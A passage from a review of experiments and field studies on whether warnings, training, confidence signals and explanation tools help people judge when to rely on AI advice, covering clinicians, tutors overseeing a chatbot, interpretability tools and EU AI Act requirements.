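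Both groups heard that the AI was very good but sometimes made errors. The distrust group also heard that some errors would be obvious to people, and that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest. It was told to stay cautious and decide case by case whether to rely on the AI. The accuracy of the AI's advice started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over three blocks of cases, and returned to 90%.

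The warning didn't help. People in the distrust group followed 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the group without the warning. Since both tasks had only two possible answers, the accuracy of people's final decisions follows from these rates and the AI's own accuracy, which was 79.7%. People were right 79.2% of the time with the warning and 79.4% without it.

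Peters and Scharlau also used signal detection theory, a method of separating how well people tell two categories apart from any general preference for one answer. The measure, *d*′ ("d prime"), is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as the person gets better at distinguishing the categories. It is calculated as

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of real images that the person calls "real", and *F* is the share of fake images that they call "real". The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A general tendency to answer "real" raises both *H* and *F*, so it isn't mistaken for skill.

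Peters and Scharlau compared each person's *d*′ when working alone with their *d*′ when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Ideally, right advice would raise it and wrong advice would leave it unchanged. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 in the distrust group and 0.68 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Right advice raised it by about 1.4 in the distrust group and 1.5 in the other, a statistically reliable difference. So if the warning had any effect, it made people benefit slightly less from good advice. Only one of the four experiments pointed towards a benefit from the warning.

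The instruction may have been too weak, since the distrust group did not report reliably more distrust than the other group. The experiments are therefore better evidence about one way of asking for distrust than about distrust itself. People who did trust the AI more, for whatever reason, gained more from its right advice and lost more from its wrong advice, as we would expect if trust affects how readily people follow any advice.

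Other warnings have worked better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light, and the AI's errors all went in the same direction. In the first experiment, 175 students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told that it was right 80% of the time, or given no figure. Those told how often it was wrong followed wrong suggestions less often and were less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning also reduced this bias.

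The warning may have worked here because the task was easy. Anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common, so people who doubted the AI could find the right answer themselves. Puppart and Aru's students mostly could not do this. Although the warning limited the harm done by the biased AI, people in Vicente and Matute's third experiment who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

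Financial incentives can also make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions that the AI answered wrongly. When participants gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, they followed the AI less and answered more accurately. But all the advice was wrong, so the experiments can't distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion of AI advice in general.

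### More caution or better judgement

Three of these studies report how often people accepted good material and how often they accepted bad material, with and without the teaching or warning. Ideally, the table would show no change in the first column of figures and a large fall in the second.

| | Teaching | Change in following right advice | Change in following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute text, no practice | −18 points | −7 points |
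| Clerc and colleagues (good and poor prompts) | Two-hour workshop with practice | −5 points | −15 points |
| Peters and Scharlau | Short instruction, no practice in judging advice | −1 point | −2 points |

Only the workshop comes close to the ideal, but the difference between its two figures wasn't significant, and both figures describe pupils' decisions about prompts, before the chatbot had answered. How those pupils judged the answers is better evidence of discrimination.

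A fall of the same size in both columns can lower accuracy. When a task has two possible answers, such a fall improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. Puppart and Aru's AI was wrong exactly half the time, and a chatbot that people use every day should be right much more often. Trials in which the AI makes many errors can therefore make general caution look more useful than it would be at work.

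The workshop lasted two hours, included hands-on practice and matched its test more closely than the text did, so any of these differences could explain the results in the table. Pupils in the workshop practised improving prompts and questioning answers, and Clerc and colleagues then measured whether they did the same with science problems. Puppart and Aru's students read about how ChatGPT works and then had to find errors in mathematical arguments, which is a different skill. A fairer comparison would give two groups two hours on the same material and include the exercises for only one group.

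The workshop also gave pupils some feedback, because they could see what each prompt produced and try again. Puppart and Aru's students never found out which solutions were wrong. Peters and Scharlau's participants got feedback while learning to sort the shapes, but not on the AI's advice. Their trust fell when the advice got much worse, and it didn't recover when the advice improved. But they performed as well with the advice after the bad period as before, so they seem to have gone back to using it much as they had at first.

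Having people make their own judgement before they see AI advice may do more than telling them to distrust it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, asked trainee teachers to choose a plan for a classroom problem and a reason for it. Of those who had AI advice, half recorded their own judgement before seeing it and half saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was right, they had 0.82 times the odds, which wasn't a significant difference, though the interval (0.60 to 1.13) doesn't rule out a real loss.

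The timing of a warning may also matter. Peters and Scharlau gave theirs only before the task. They mention an earlier study in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance, and suggest it may have worked because it stayed on screen throughout.

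## Experiments with guidance available during the task

Unlike a lesson, guidance that stays on the screen doesn't have to be remembered, and users can see it when they make a decision. The students who studied Lai and colleagues' rules wanted this kind of help, but a button that opened the rules did not significantly improve accuracy. Users still have to open the rules, read them and work out which one applies.

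Guidance during the task also has drawbacks. A note takes time to read on every case, rather than once like a lesson. People may stop reading a message that is always there, a problem called alert fatigue. An unsure user may also defer to the guide as readily as to the AI.

A fixed message such as "Check this answer" also gives no clue about whether an answer is right, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. It can improve judgement only by prompting people to use what they already know. A message that varies from case to case can give them new information, but that information can be wrong.

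### Descriptions of where the model fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short descriptions of the kinds of cases a model gets wrong. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw both the answers and the descriptions.

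The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only three of ten cases from two groups where it performed poorly. On those ten, the third set of participants saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so they didn't have to recognise a weak case themselves.

| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with descriptions, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher |
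| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher |

These gains combine the effect of the AI with the effect of the descriptions. People who had descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. With 25 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

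The best evidence that the descriptions helped comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on them than people without AI, who could often tell the two species apart. People who also saw the description did about as well as those without AI, so the description seems to have undone harm caused by the AI's wrong answers.

On hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy in the weak groups. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on all ten flagged reviews and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for someone who always followed it. Few participants can have done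 this consistently. Telling them to choose the opposite of the AI's answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

The satellite images left little room for improvement. People were right about 90% of the time without help, while the AI was right in 73% of cases.

Cabrera and colleagues propose a second mechanism, which is that people who know where the AI fails may rely on it more everywhere else. On ordinary hotel reviews, people with descriptions were about 20 points more accurate than people without AI, and people who saw only the AI's answers were about 14 points more accurate. But the two groups with AI did not differ significantly on the ordinary cases in any task, so this mechanism remains a hypothesis.

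People may also need practice to use the descriptions. Among participants who had them, accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per case on hotel reviews and 0.3 on birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points over the session. Both trends were significant, but the analysis was exploratory, and Cabrera and colleagues did not report whether they were steeper than in the other groups.

The design probably favoured the descriptions, because Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate, well above its actual 73%. People with the descriptions had warnings about most of its errors, while the other group had only the inflated figure. Some of the benefit may have come from correcting a false impression that the experiment had created.

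### Fixed messages and case-specific signals

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a fixed disclaimer with a signal that varied. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers.

One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw it with words highlighted in red or pink where the model had been less certain of its wording, and a key to the colours on every page. A fourth saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

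| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With answer implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer was the only addition that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (*p* = .04). None of the three did so on the jars. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this kind, counting three definitions of reliance for the jars, and only the disclaimer's result was below .05, so it could easily be luck. The disclaimer did not significantly improve final accuracy.

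*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review of how people use AI advice from companies and other organisations, cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour. The results on the logic questions fit that reading poorly, because the disclaimer appeared to improve behaviour there.

The highlighting took people significantly longer to read and lowered their opinion of the advice. It may have failed because it marked uncertainty about individual words rather than about the conclusion. A language model can give two synonyms similar probabilities even when it strongly favours one conclusion, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false conclusion. The key defined red as "uncertain" without specifying that the uncertainty concerned individual words.

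Bo and colleagues also doubt that the disclaimer would keep working. Each participant saw it only four times, while a regular chatbot user might see it thousands of times. They suggest showing such a message only when errors are especially likely, which would make it a case-specific signal.

Adding detail to a general warning doesn't necessarily help people decide when to rely on an AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 500 participants cards describing the risks of using chatbots for health information, while others saw only a standard disclaimer. The cards lowered trust but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Participants read the cards before seeing any conversations, and the researchers did not test whether people's decisions improved.

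*Beyond Predictions* offers better evidence for case-specific signals. Its 272 participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, and learned after each case whether they were right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

| Information from the AI | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer, after an introduction giving its accuracy as 80% | 79.6% |
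| Answer and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups were significantly more accurate than people without AI, but the researchers recruited the people without AI separately, so that comparison wasn't randomised. Among the four groups with AI, which were randomly assigned, showing the AI's confidence raised accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with showing only its answer. Judging by the published standard errors, that difference is borderline significant, and the 2.5-point gain from showing accuracy on similar people could be due to chance.

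People followed these signals even when the signals were misleading. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with low confidence and half with high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who also saw a signal followed the AI less on the low-confidence errors and more on the high-confidence ones. A confidence score can therefore reduce over-reliance only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong.

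Together, these experiments support case-specific information slightly more than fixed reference material. An overall accuracy figure and a button for opening the rules had no clear effect, and the disclaimer worked on one of two tasks. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions fall between the two types because the text was fixed but appeared only on relevant cases. Mozannar and colleagues showed similar recommendations during the traffic-light task, but these did not significantly improve accuracy without the lessons.

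The 2026 trial of on-screen prompts with 72 AI-trained physicians combined a fixed message stating the model's usual accuracy with colour-coded signals of confidence. Comparing physicians who had both with physicians who had neither tests the combination but can't show which part caused any effect.

### Help with checking the AI's answers

Guidance can also direct people towards evidence instead of telling them how much to trust an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in the second of two studies in *Confirmation bias*. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

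Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right on 75% of the questions, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by the same model and ranked by priority. For a translation about crying at a funeral, the first item was to look up the Lojban word that the AI had translated as "cry".

The lists did not help. People who had them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people who didn't (*p* = .19). The experiment was precise enough to make a gain of more than about one percentage point unlikely. Participants would have got 75% right by accepting every answer from GPT-4, and a separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI averaged 73%.

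In the first wave of 67 people, those with lists did significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave of 39, those with lists did about as well as the others. Before the second wave, Recchia and colleagues introduced a $15 bonus for each right answer and changed some of the instructions. Either change might explain the difference between the waves, as might the second wave's small size.

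Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, with or without the list. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. An answer can contain several true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion, so someone who verifies the true ones may feel reassured.

The lists slightly weakened people's confidence in the AI, but only when it was right. People with lists moved less towards its correct answers than people without them, but just as much towards its wrong ones.

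The lists themselves may have been poor. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and following the others would have used up research time and attention. Poor suggestions are a particular risk when a model writes the guide to its own answers, because whatever led it to the wrong answer may also lead it to suggest the wrong checks. A list written by an expert might be better, though Recchia and colleagues didn't test one.

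He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested guides to AI explanations. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on seven of them. One group saw no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five types of explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals. The rest had a chat assistant that helped them choose among the same five types. Depending on the group, the assistant followed a fixed script, followed a script adapted to the user's reasons, or used a language model that could answer free-form questions.

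| Help with explanations | Average time | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 minutes | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 52 minutes | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Adapted chat | 45 minutes | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 62 minutes | 48% | 11% | 63% |

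Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone. All four kinds of help made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. The explanations account for part of this effect, so the dashboard is the fairer comparison for the chat assistants. People with the language-model assistant kept significantly fewer of their right answers than people with the dashboard, and they were worse at identifying the features that mattered most to the AI.

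The assistants also slowed people down. People with the language-model version took nearly three times as long as people without explanations. Some of the extra time was unavoidable, because users had to open at least two types of explanation in each conversation. He and colleagues suspect that a fluent assistant makes people feel they understand the AI better than they do.

### Legends, cheat sheets and worked examples

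A simpler kind of guidance would explain how to read the display, such as a line beside the hotel review saying what the colours mean and that they don't show whether the model is right. No published experiment seems to have given a random subset of participants a legend, cheat sheet or worked example beside an AI explanation and measured whether their decisions improved. Bo and colleagues showed a colour key, but everyone who saw highlighted words also saw the key, so its effect is unknown.

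Nineteen people with basic knowledge of data science tested *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), a tool that explains predictions with rules and charts. The biggest disadvantage they reported was the lack of detailed instructions for interpreting the explanations.

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) comes closest to testing a legend. It adds written explanations to charts made with SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution. Laypeople found the charts easier to understand with general text, and easier still with text adapted to the context. People with expertise in the field could already read the charts and saw little difference between the two kinds of text. Participants rated how understandable the explanations seemed, so the results don't show whether they interpreted the charts correctly.

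People may use a reference badly even when it stays in view. In the experiment with Wikipedia questions, people with accurate rules on screen often chose the wrong questions to give the AI. A trial of a legend would therefore need to test people's decisions as well as their understanding of the display.

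## Studies of professionals and analysts using explanations at work

Most people in the experiments so far were new to the task, and few spent more than an hour on it. Interviews, workshops and small field studies include people who know the work, such as intensive-care nurses and university tutors, and sometimes follow them for months. They also record people's reasons, which error scores can't show. For example, a clinician who did worse after seeing explanations might say that the explanations discouraged them from looking at the AI's answer at all.

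These studies can't show whether training works, because they usually involve about a dozen people and have no untrained group for comparison. Much of what they report is also based on what participants expect to find useful, which may not be what helps them.

### What clinicians ask for before they start

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *"Hello AI"*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know from the start what the model was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what point of view its predictions reflected. They compared the predictions to a colleague's second opinion, which is easier to interpret if you know the colleague's standards, such as whether they call most borderline tissue cancerous.

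A short introduction could cover all of this, and would be more like the lessons on traffic lights than a tutorial on reading coloured words. But the interviews show only that pathologists wanted this information, not that it improves their diagnoses.

More recent interviews have focused on the explanations themselves. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of a prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. Most preferred the SHAP chart, which they found intuitive. They valued the counterfactual because it suggested what to do, though a change that would lower the model's estimate isn't necessarily a treatment. They found the third, an if-then rule, too superficial.

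In the finished system, cardiologists would first complete an interactive tutorial, read a printed guide and assess their own understanding. The interviews didn't test any of these steps. The self-assessment looks the least promising, because people in several experiments said they understood models whose outputs they could barely predict. It would be better to have cardiologists predict a few of the model's outputs and then show them the answers.

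Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The tool warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate, and lists the three factors that contributed most to the warning. Six of the 14 said that the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. Two mentioned experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought junior staff were "the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people".

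Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations are critical for establishing trust at first but matter less as users become familiar with a tool. This is a plausible prediction, and it matches the stroke therapists who wanted a trial period because they come to trust colleagues by working with them. However, none of the 14 interviewees had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, and each was interviewed only once, for up to an hour. To observe trust changing, the researchers would have had to interview the same people again after they had used the tool for some months.

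Rahman and colleagues also showed participants cases in which two explanation methods disagreed. For one patient, the first method listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, while the second method didn't list it. This didn't worry the clinicians much, provided that the alert was accurate. Both alerts in the exercise were accurate, but a nurse at the bedside doesn't know in advance whether an alert is accurate. An explanation that leaves out the obvious sign might be a reason to check the patient's chart or a fault in the explanation method. The interviews can't show whether clinicians would learn to tell the difference.

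### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured what clinicians did as well as what they said. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated by eye how far a pregnancy had progressed from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head. This was new to them, because they normally measure the head and consult a growth chart.

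Each clinician assessed 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They saw only the image in the first stage, the image and the AI's estimate in the second, and an explanation as well in the third. The AI gave its estimate as a range of about two weeks. The explanation marked parts of the image and showed similar-looking parts of images from the AI's training data, on the principle of "this looks like that".

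| | Image only | With AI estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The AI's estimates clearly helped the clinicians, but they would have done better by copying them, since the AI alone was off by 9.4 days on average. Adding explanations improved the clinicians' estimates further, but not significantly (*p* = .6). Nicolson and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups, though the same ten clinicians took part in every stage. Comparing each clinician with themselves, using the published individual changes, gives a *p*-value of about .35 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

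Six clinicians improved when the explanations appeared, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Some of the smaller changes mean little. Two clinicians stayed within the AI's range on every image in both stages, and their average errors still shifted by 1.1 and 0.4 days, presumably because they picked different days within the range.

Two clinicians' errors rose by more than four days. One of them stopped revealing the AI's predictions and said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This clinician's agreement with the AI fell from 97% to 69%. The other, whose error rose the most, wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion.

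Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved more (*r* = −.74 between the rating and the change in error). In most of the experiments on first impressions, by contrast, satisfaction was a poor guide to performance. With only ten people, a few unusual cases could produce this correlation.

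#### Does the fixed order mix learning with the effect of explanations?

The clinicians all saw the explanations last, after making 130 estimates. The measure of reliance compares a person's estimates of an image before and after advice, so the images were apparently the same in every stage. By the third stage, the clinicians would have seen every image twice and the AI's estimate of it once. They could have learned from the AI's estimates what a head looks like at 30 weeks, as the medical trainees seem to have learned about lung cancer from an AI's answers.

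Learning of this kind could account for the whole 1.4-day improvement. It could also hide harm from the explanations. If practice alone would have reduced the average error by three days, the explanations made it 1.6 days larger than it would otherwise have been. Boredom has the opposite effect, and could explain why some people did worse on their third pass through the images. The order is less of a problem for the effect of the AI's estimates, because practice without feedback is unlikely to double the share of answers that fall within the AI's range.

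A second group that repeated the task with estimates but no explanations would have helped distinguish between these possibilities. It would also have shown how much individual clinicians' errors vary between attempts, and so whether four people getting worse is more than expected without explanations.

Everyone also received written instructions and a demonstration video for each stage. These described how to read the explanations but not how to use them, to avoid influencing the clinicians' behaviour. Some clinicians were still confused. One found that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". None of the ten had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that future studies vary the training and follow people who use such a tool for months, since their own study captured only immediate reactions.

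### Overseeing an AI instead of redoing its work

Someone who used to do a task may find it hard to oversee an AI that now does it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with 12 people who had experience marking work in computer science or psychology. An AI had marked 41 answers to each of two exercises, and participants had 20 minutes to check its marks against a sample solution. They saw no explanations for the marks.

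Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. With 82 answers in 20 minutes, they had less than 15 seconds for each. All four groups later called this approach inefficient. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" because the answers looked like an exam.

In discussion, participants proposed checking only some of the answers: those with full marks or none, unusual answers, and cases where a student had narrowly failed. This choice determines which errors an overseer can find. Someone who checks only the fails will catch an AI that is too strict with weak students but miss one that is too generous. One participant who concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad because the only possible correction was to take marks away.

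We can't tell from the workshops which approach catches the most errors, because Faas and colleagues analysed what participants said about their experience and didn't report how many wrong marks they found. Regrading can sometimes be useful. The trainee teachers who made their own judgement before seeing an AI's advice were better at resisting misleading advice. An overseer with enough time might do well to mark a sample of answers independently, and a newcomer who doesn't know where the AI tends to go wrong has few other ways to check it. One workshop participant said the switch to overseeing would have been easier with more information about the system.

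#### Three months of checking a chatbot

Longer practice on the job might solve the problem. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on anything the assistant should have done differently. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors read ordinary chat logs, so the study provides evidence about oversight in general, not about explanations.

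The tutors' sense of mastery didn't grow with practice at first. Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor's ratings rose. The tutors didn't know whether their comments had any effect, and they disagreed about what the assistant should be doing. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and then seen it "as the opposite" in another. The tutors called the work tiring and boring, and mentioned it less and less in the weekly meetings.

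In week 9, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another and message students. Tutors also received comments on their reviews, and the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had asked for. By the second workshop, mastery ratings had risen for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other.

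This looks like an effect of feedback, since the tutors had worked for two months without learning whether their judgements were any good. But all the changes were introduced at the same time, and no group of tutors kept the old interface. The ratings are also hard to interpret. Tutors said sharing conversations gave them a sense of community, yet seven of the eight rated the work as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature made tutors notice what had been missing. Ratings of mastery could shift for similar reasons without any change in skill.

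More practice could not have made the tutors accurate, because nobody had decided what counted as a mistake. Researchers can give feedback on lung scans because a nodule is either malignant or not. But whether a learning assistant gave away too much of an answer depends on the course's goals, and Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to settle this because an interface can't. For most of the term, the tutors had neither clear standards nor feedback on past outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for human oversight, lists both among the things that help overseers interpret what they see.

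### Tools that show a model's internal features

Researchers and engineers have begun to use tools that show what happens inside a model. Many of these tools rely on a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that converts the model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea, such as sports statistics. The user has to work out what a feature means from examples that activate it, and then whether it affects the model's answer.

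Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool of this kind for models that sort texts into categories. Their example model sorts news articles into four topics, and the autoencoder finds 6,144 features in it. That is too many to read through, so the tool ranks them. For example, a user may want to investigate technology articles that the model mistook for business news. For each feature, the tool calculates what share of the articles that activate it are mistakes of this kind, and it lists the features with the highest shares first.

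Five doctoral students tried the tool in two-hour video calls. All of them worked on interpreting machine-learning models and already knew about sparse autoencoders. They had a tutorial, practised on one model, answered questions that checked whether they could read the charts, and then spent 30 minutes exploring the news model. This is a sensible way to introduce a complicated tool, but its value is unknown because all the participants received the training and the study did not test what they had found.

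The students' questions afterwards are more informative. The tool showed only the few words around each place where a feature was active, and several students wanted the whole article. Without it, they couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. Words outside the extract can also influence a feature, so a user who copies an extract into the tool's test box may not get the same result. Showing the full article would be simpler than warning people about this in a tutorial.

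#### Changing a feature to see what happens

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, let eight machine-learning researchers and engineers change a model's features as well as look at them, which is called steering. If a feature's activation is *a*, moving a slider to *m* changes it to

*a*′ = *a*(1 + *m*)

The slider runs from −1 to 1. A feature with an activation of 3.3 falls to 0 at −1 and doubles to 6.6 at 1. In one example, the model labels a female doctor as a nurse, and the user switches off a feature for "woman" to see whether the label changes.

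Eight participants did two tasks with an image model. In the first, words written on a picture led the model to a wrong answer. In the second, swapping a man for a woman shifted its answer towards a lower-status job. Participants first examined the features without being able to change them, then got sliders to adjust them. All eight corrected the model's answers in both tasks.

Participants needed an average of 2.1 attempts in the first task and 1.5 in the second. Labarta and colleagues think this probably reflects learning, since everyone did the tasks in the same order, but they note that most participants found the second task easier. The difference could also be due to chance, since five people needed fewer attempts the second time, two needed more and one needed the same number. To separate learning from difficulty, the study would have needed half the participants to start with the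 other task.

The same problem affects the main finding. Before they had the sliders, two participants strongly trusted the explanations, because they found them plausible. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on what happened when they changed a feature. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that growing familiarity with the task and the tool may have contributed to this change.

People could use the sliders without understanding them. Only one participant knew that the slider multiplied the feature's activation. Others thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and one thought they were retraining it. Another participant fixed the first problem on the fourth attempt without working out what it was. Success was also easier than it would be for an analyst at work who doesn't know the right answer, because the screen showed the correct label and participants could keep moving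 sliders until the model's answer matched it.

#### Internal features for beginners

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of these research techniques for people with no background in AI. The tool shows a language model's internal state at each layer as the words closest to it. Users can drag a state from one sentence into another. If they move the right one from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the Colosseum, the model completes the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

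Unlike most studies in this section, this one assigned people to groups at random. Thirty-two people used PatchLens with a guided tutorial, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool that shows how a language model is built. Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The whole study typically took participants just under an hour.

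| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 7.4 of 13 | 8.7 of 13 |
| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 people | 1 of 29 people |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (95% confidence interval from 2.8 questions lower with PatchLens to 0.3 higher). This makes a meaningful advantage for PatchLens unlikely, but Transformer Explainer could still have a sizeable one. PatchLens users nevertheless rated their understanding about as highly as Transformer Explainer users did.

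It isn't known how much either tool taught, because nobody took the test beforehand and no group went without a tool. People may have known most of the answers already. The clearest difference is that PatchLens users experimented far more with sentences of their own, partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example. The extra experimenting didn't produce better scores, but the test covered only what both tools could teach and left out what people might learn by moving internal states around.

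Seeing inside a model can also make people less confident that they understand it. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop on one of the techniques for 13 philosophy students. One student with a computer-science background wrote afterwards, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The students who lost confidence had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues think these students were correcting an inflated view of their own knowledge. They may be right, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

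### Practice when there is no clear right answer

The terms over-reliance and under-reliance make sense only if somebody can know the right answer, which is often impossible in child protection. A risk score may predict a recorded outcome, such as whether a child will later enter foster care, while the worker has to decide whether a reported concern needs investigating now. The worker also has information that the model lacks, such as what the caller said.

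Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, proposed judging people by how they use a model's score. They define critical use as weighing the model's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. In a randomised online experiment, they gave novices quick, low-stakes practice at screening reports of child maltreatment with the help of risk scores. With practice, the novices came to disagree with the scores in ways that resembled experienced workers' disagreements. Their written reasons show that they used the stories in the case reports, which the model didn't have, to decide when to depart from the score.

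This is more encouraging than the results of general warnings, because the novices learned where their own information was better rather than simply becoming more suspicious. But novices who resemble experienced workers aren't necessarily right. Experienced workers may share blind spots or prejudices, and training people to disagree as they do would pass those on. The participants were also novices working online whose decisions didn't affect real families, so the experiment doesn't show what the same practice would do for people already in the job.

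### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some training and guidance a legal duty. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this requirement from 27 July 2026.

Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy and consider what staff already know, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But they don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of competence, according to AI Campus in *EU AI Act* (2026).

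The Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and education:

- Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use. Where applicable, these must include information that helps users interpret the system's output.
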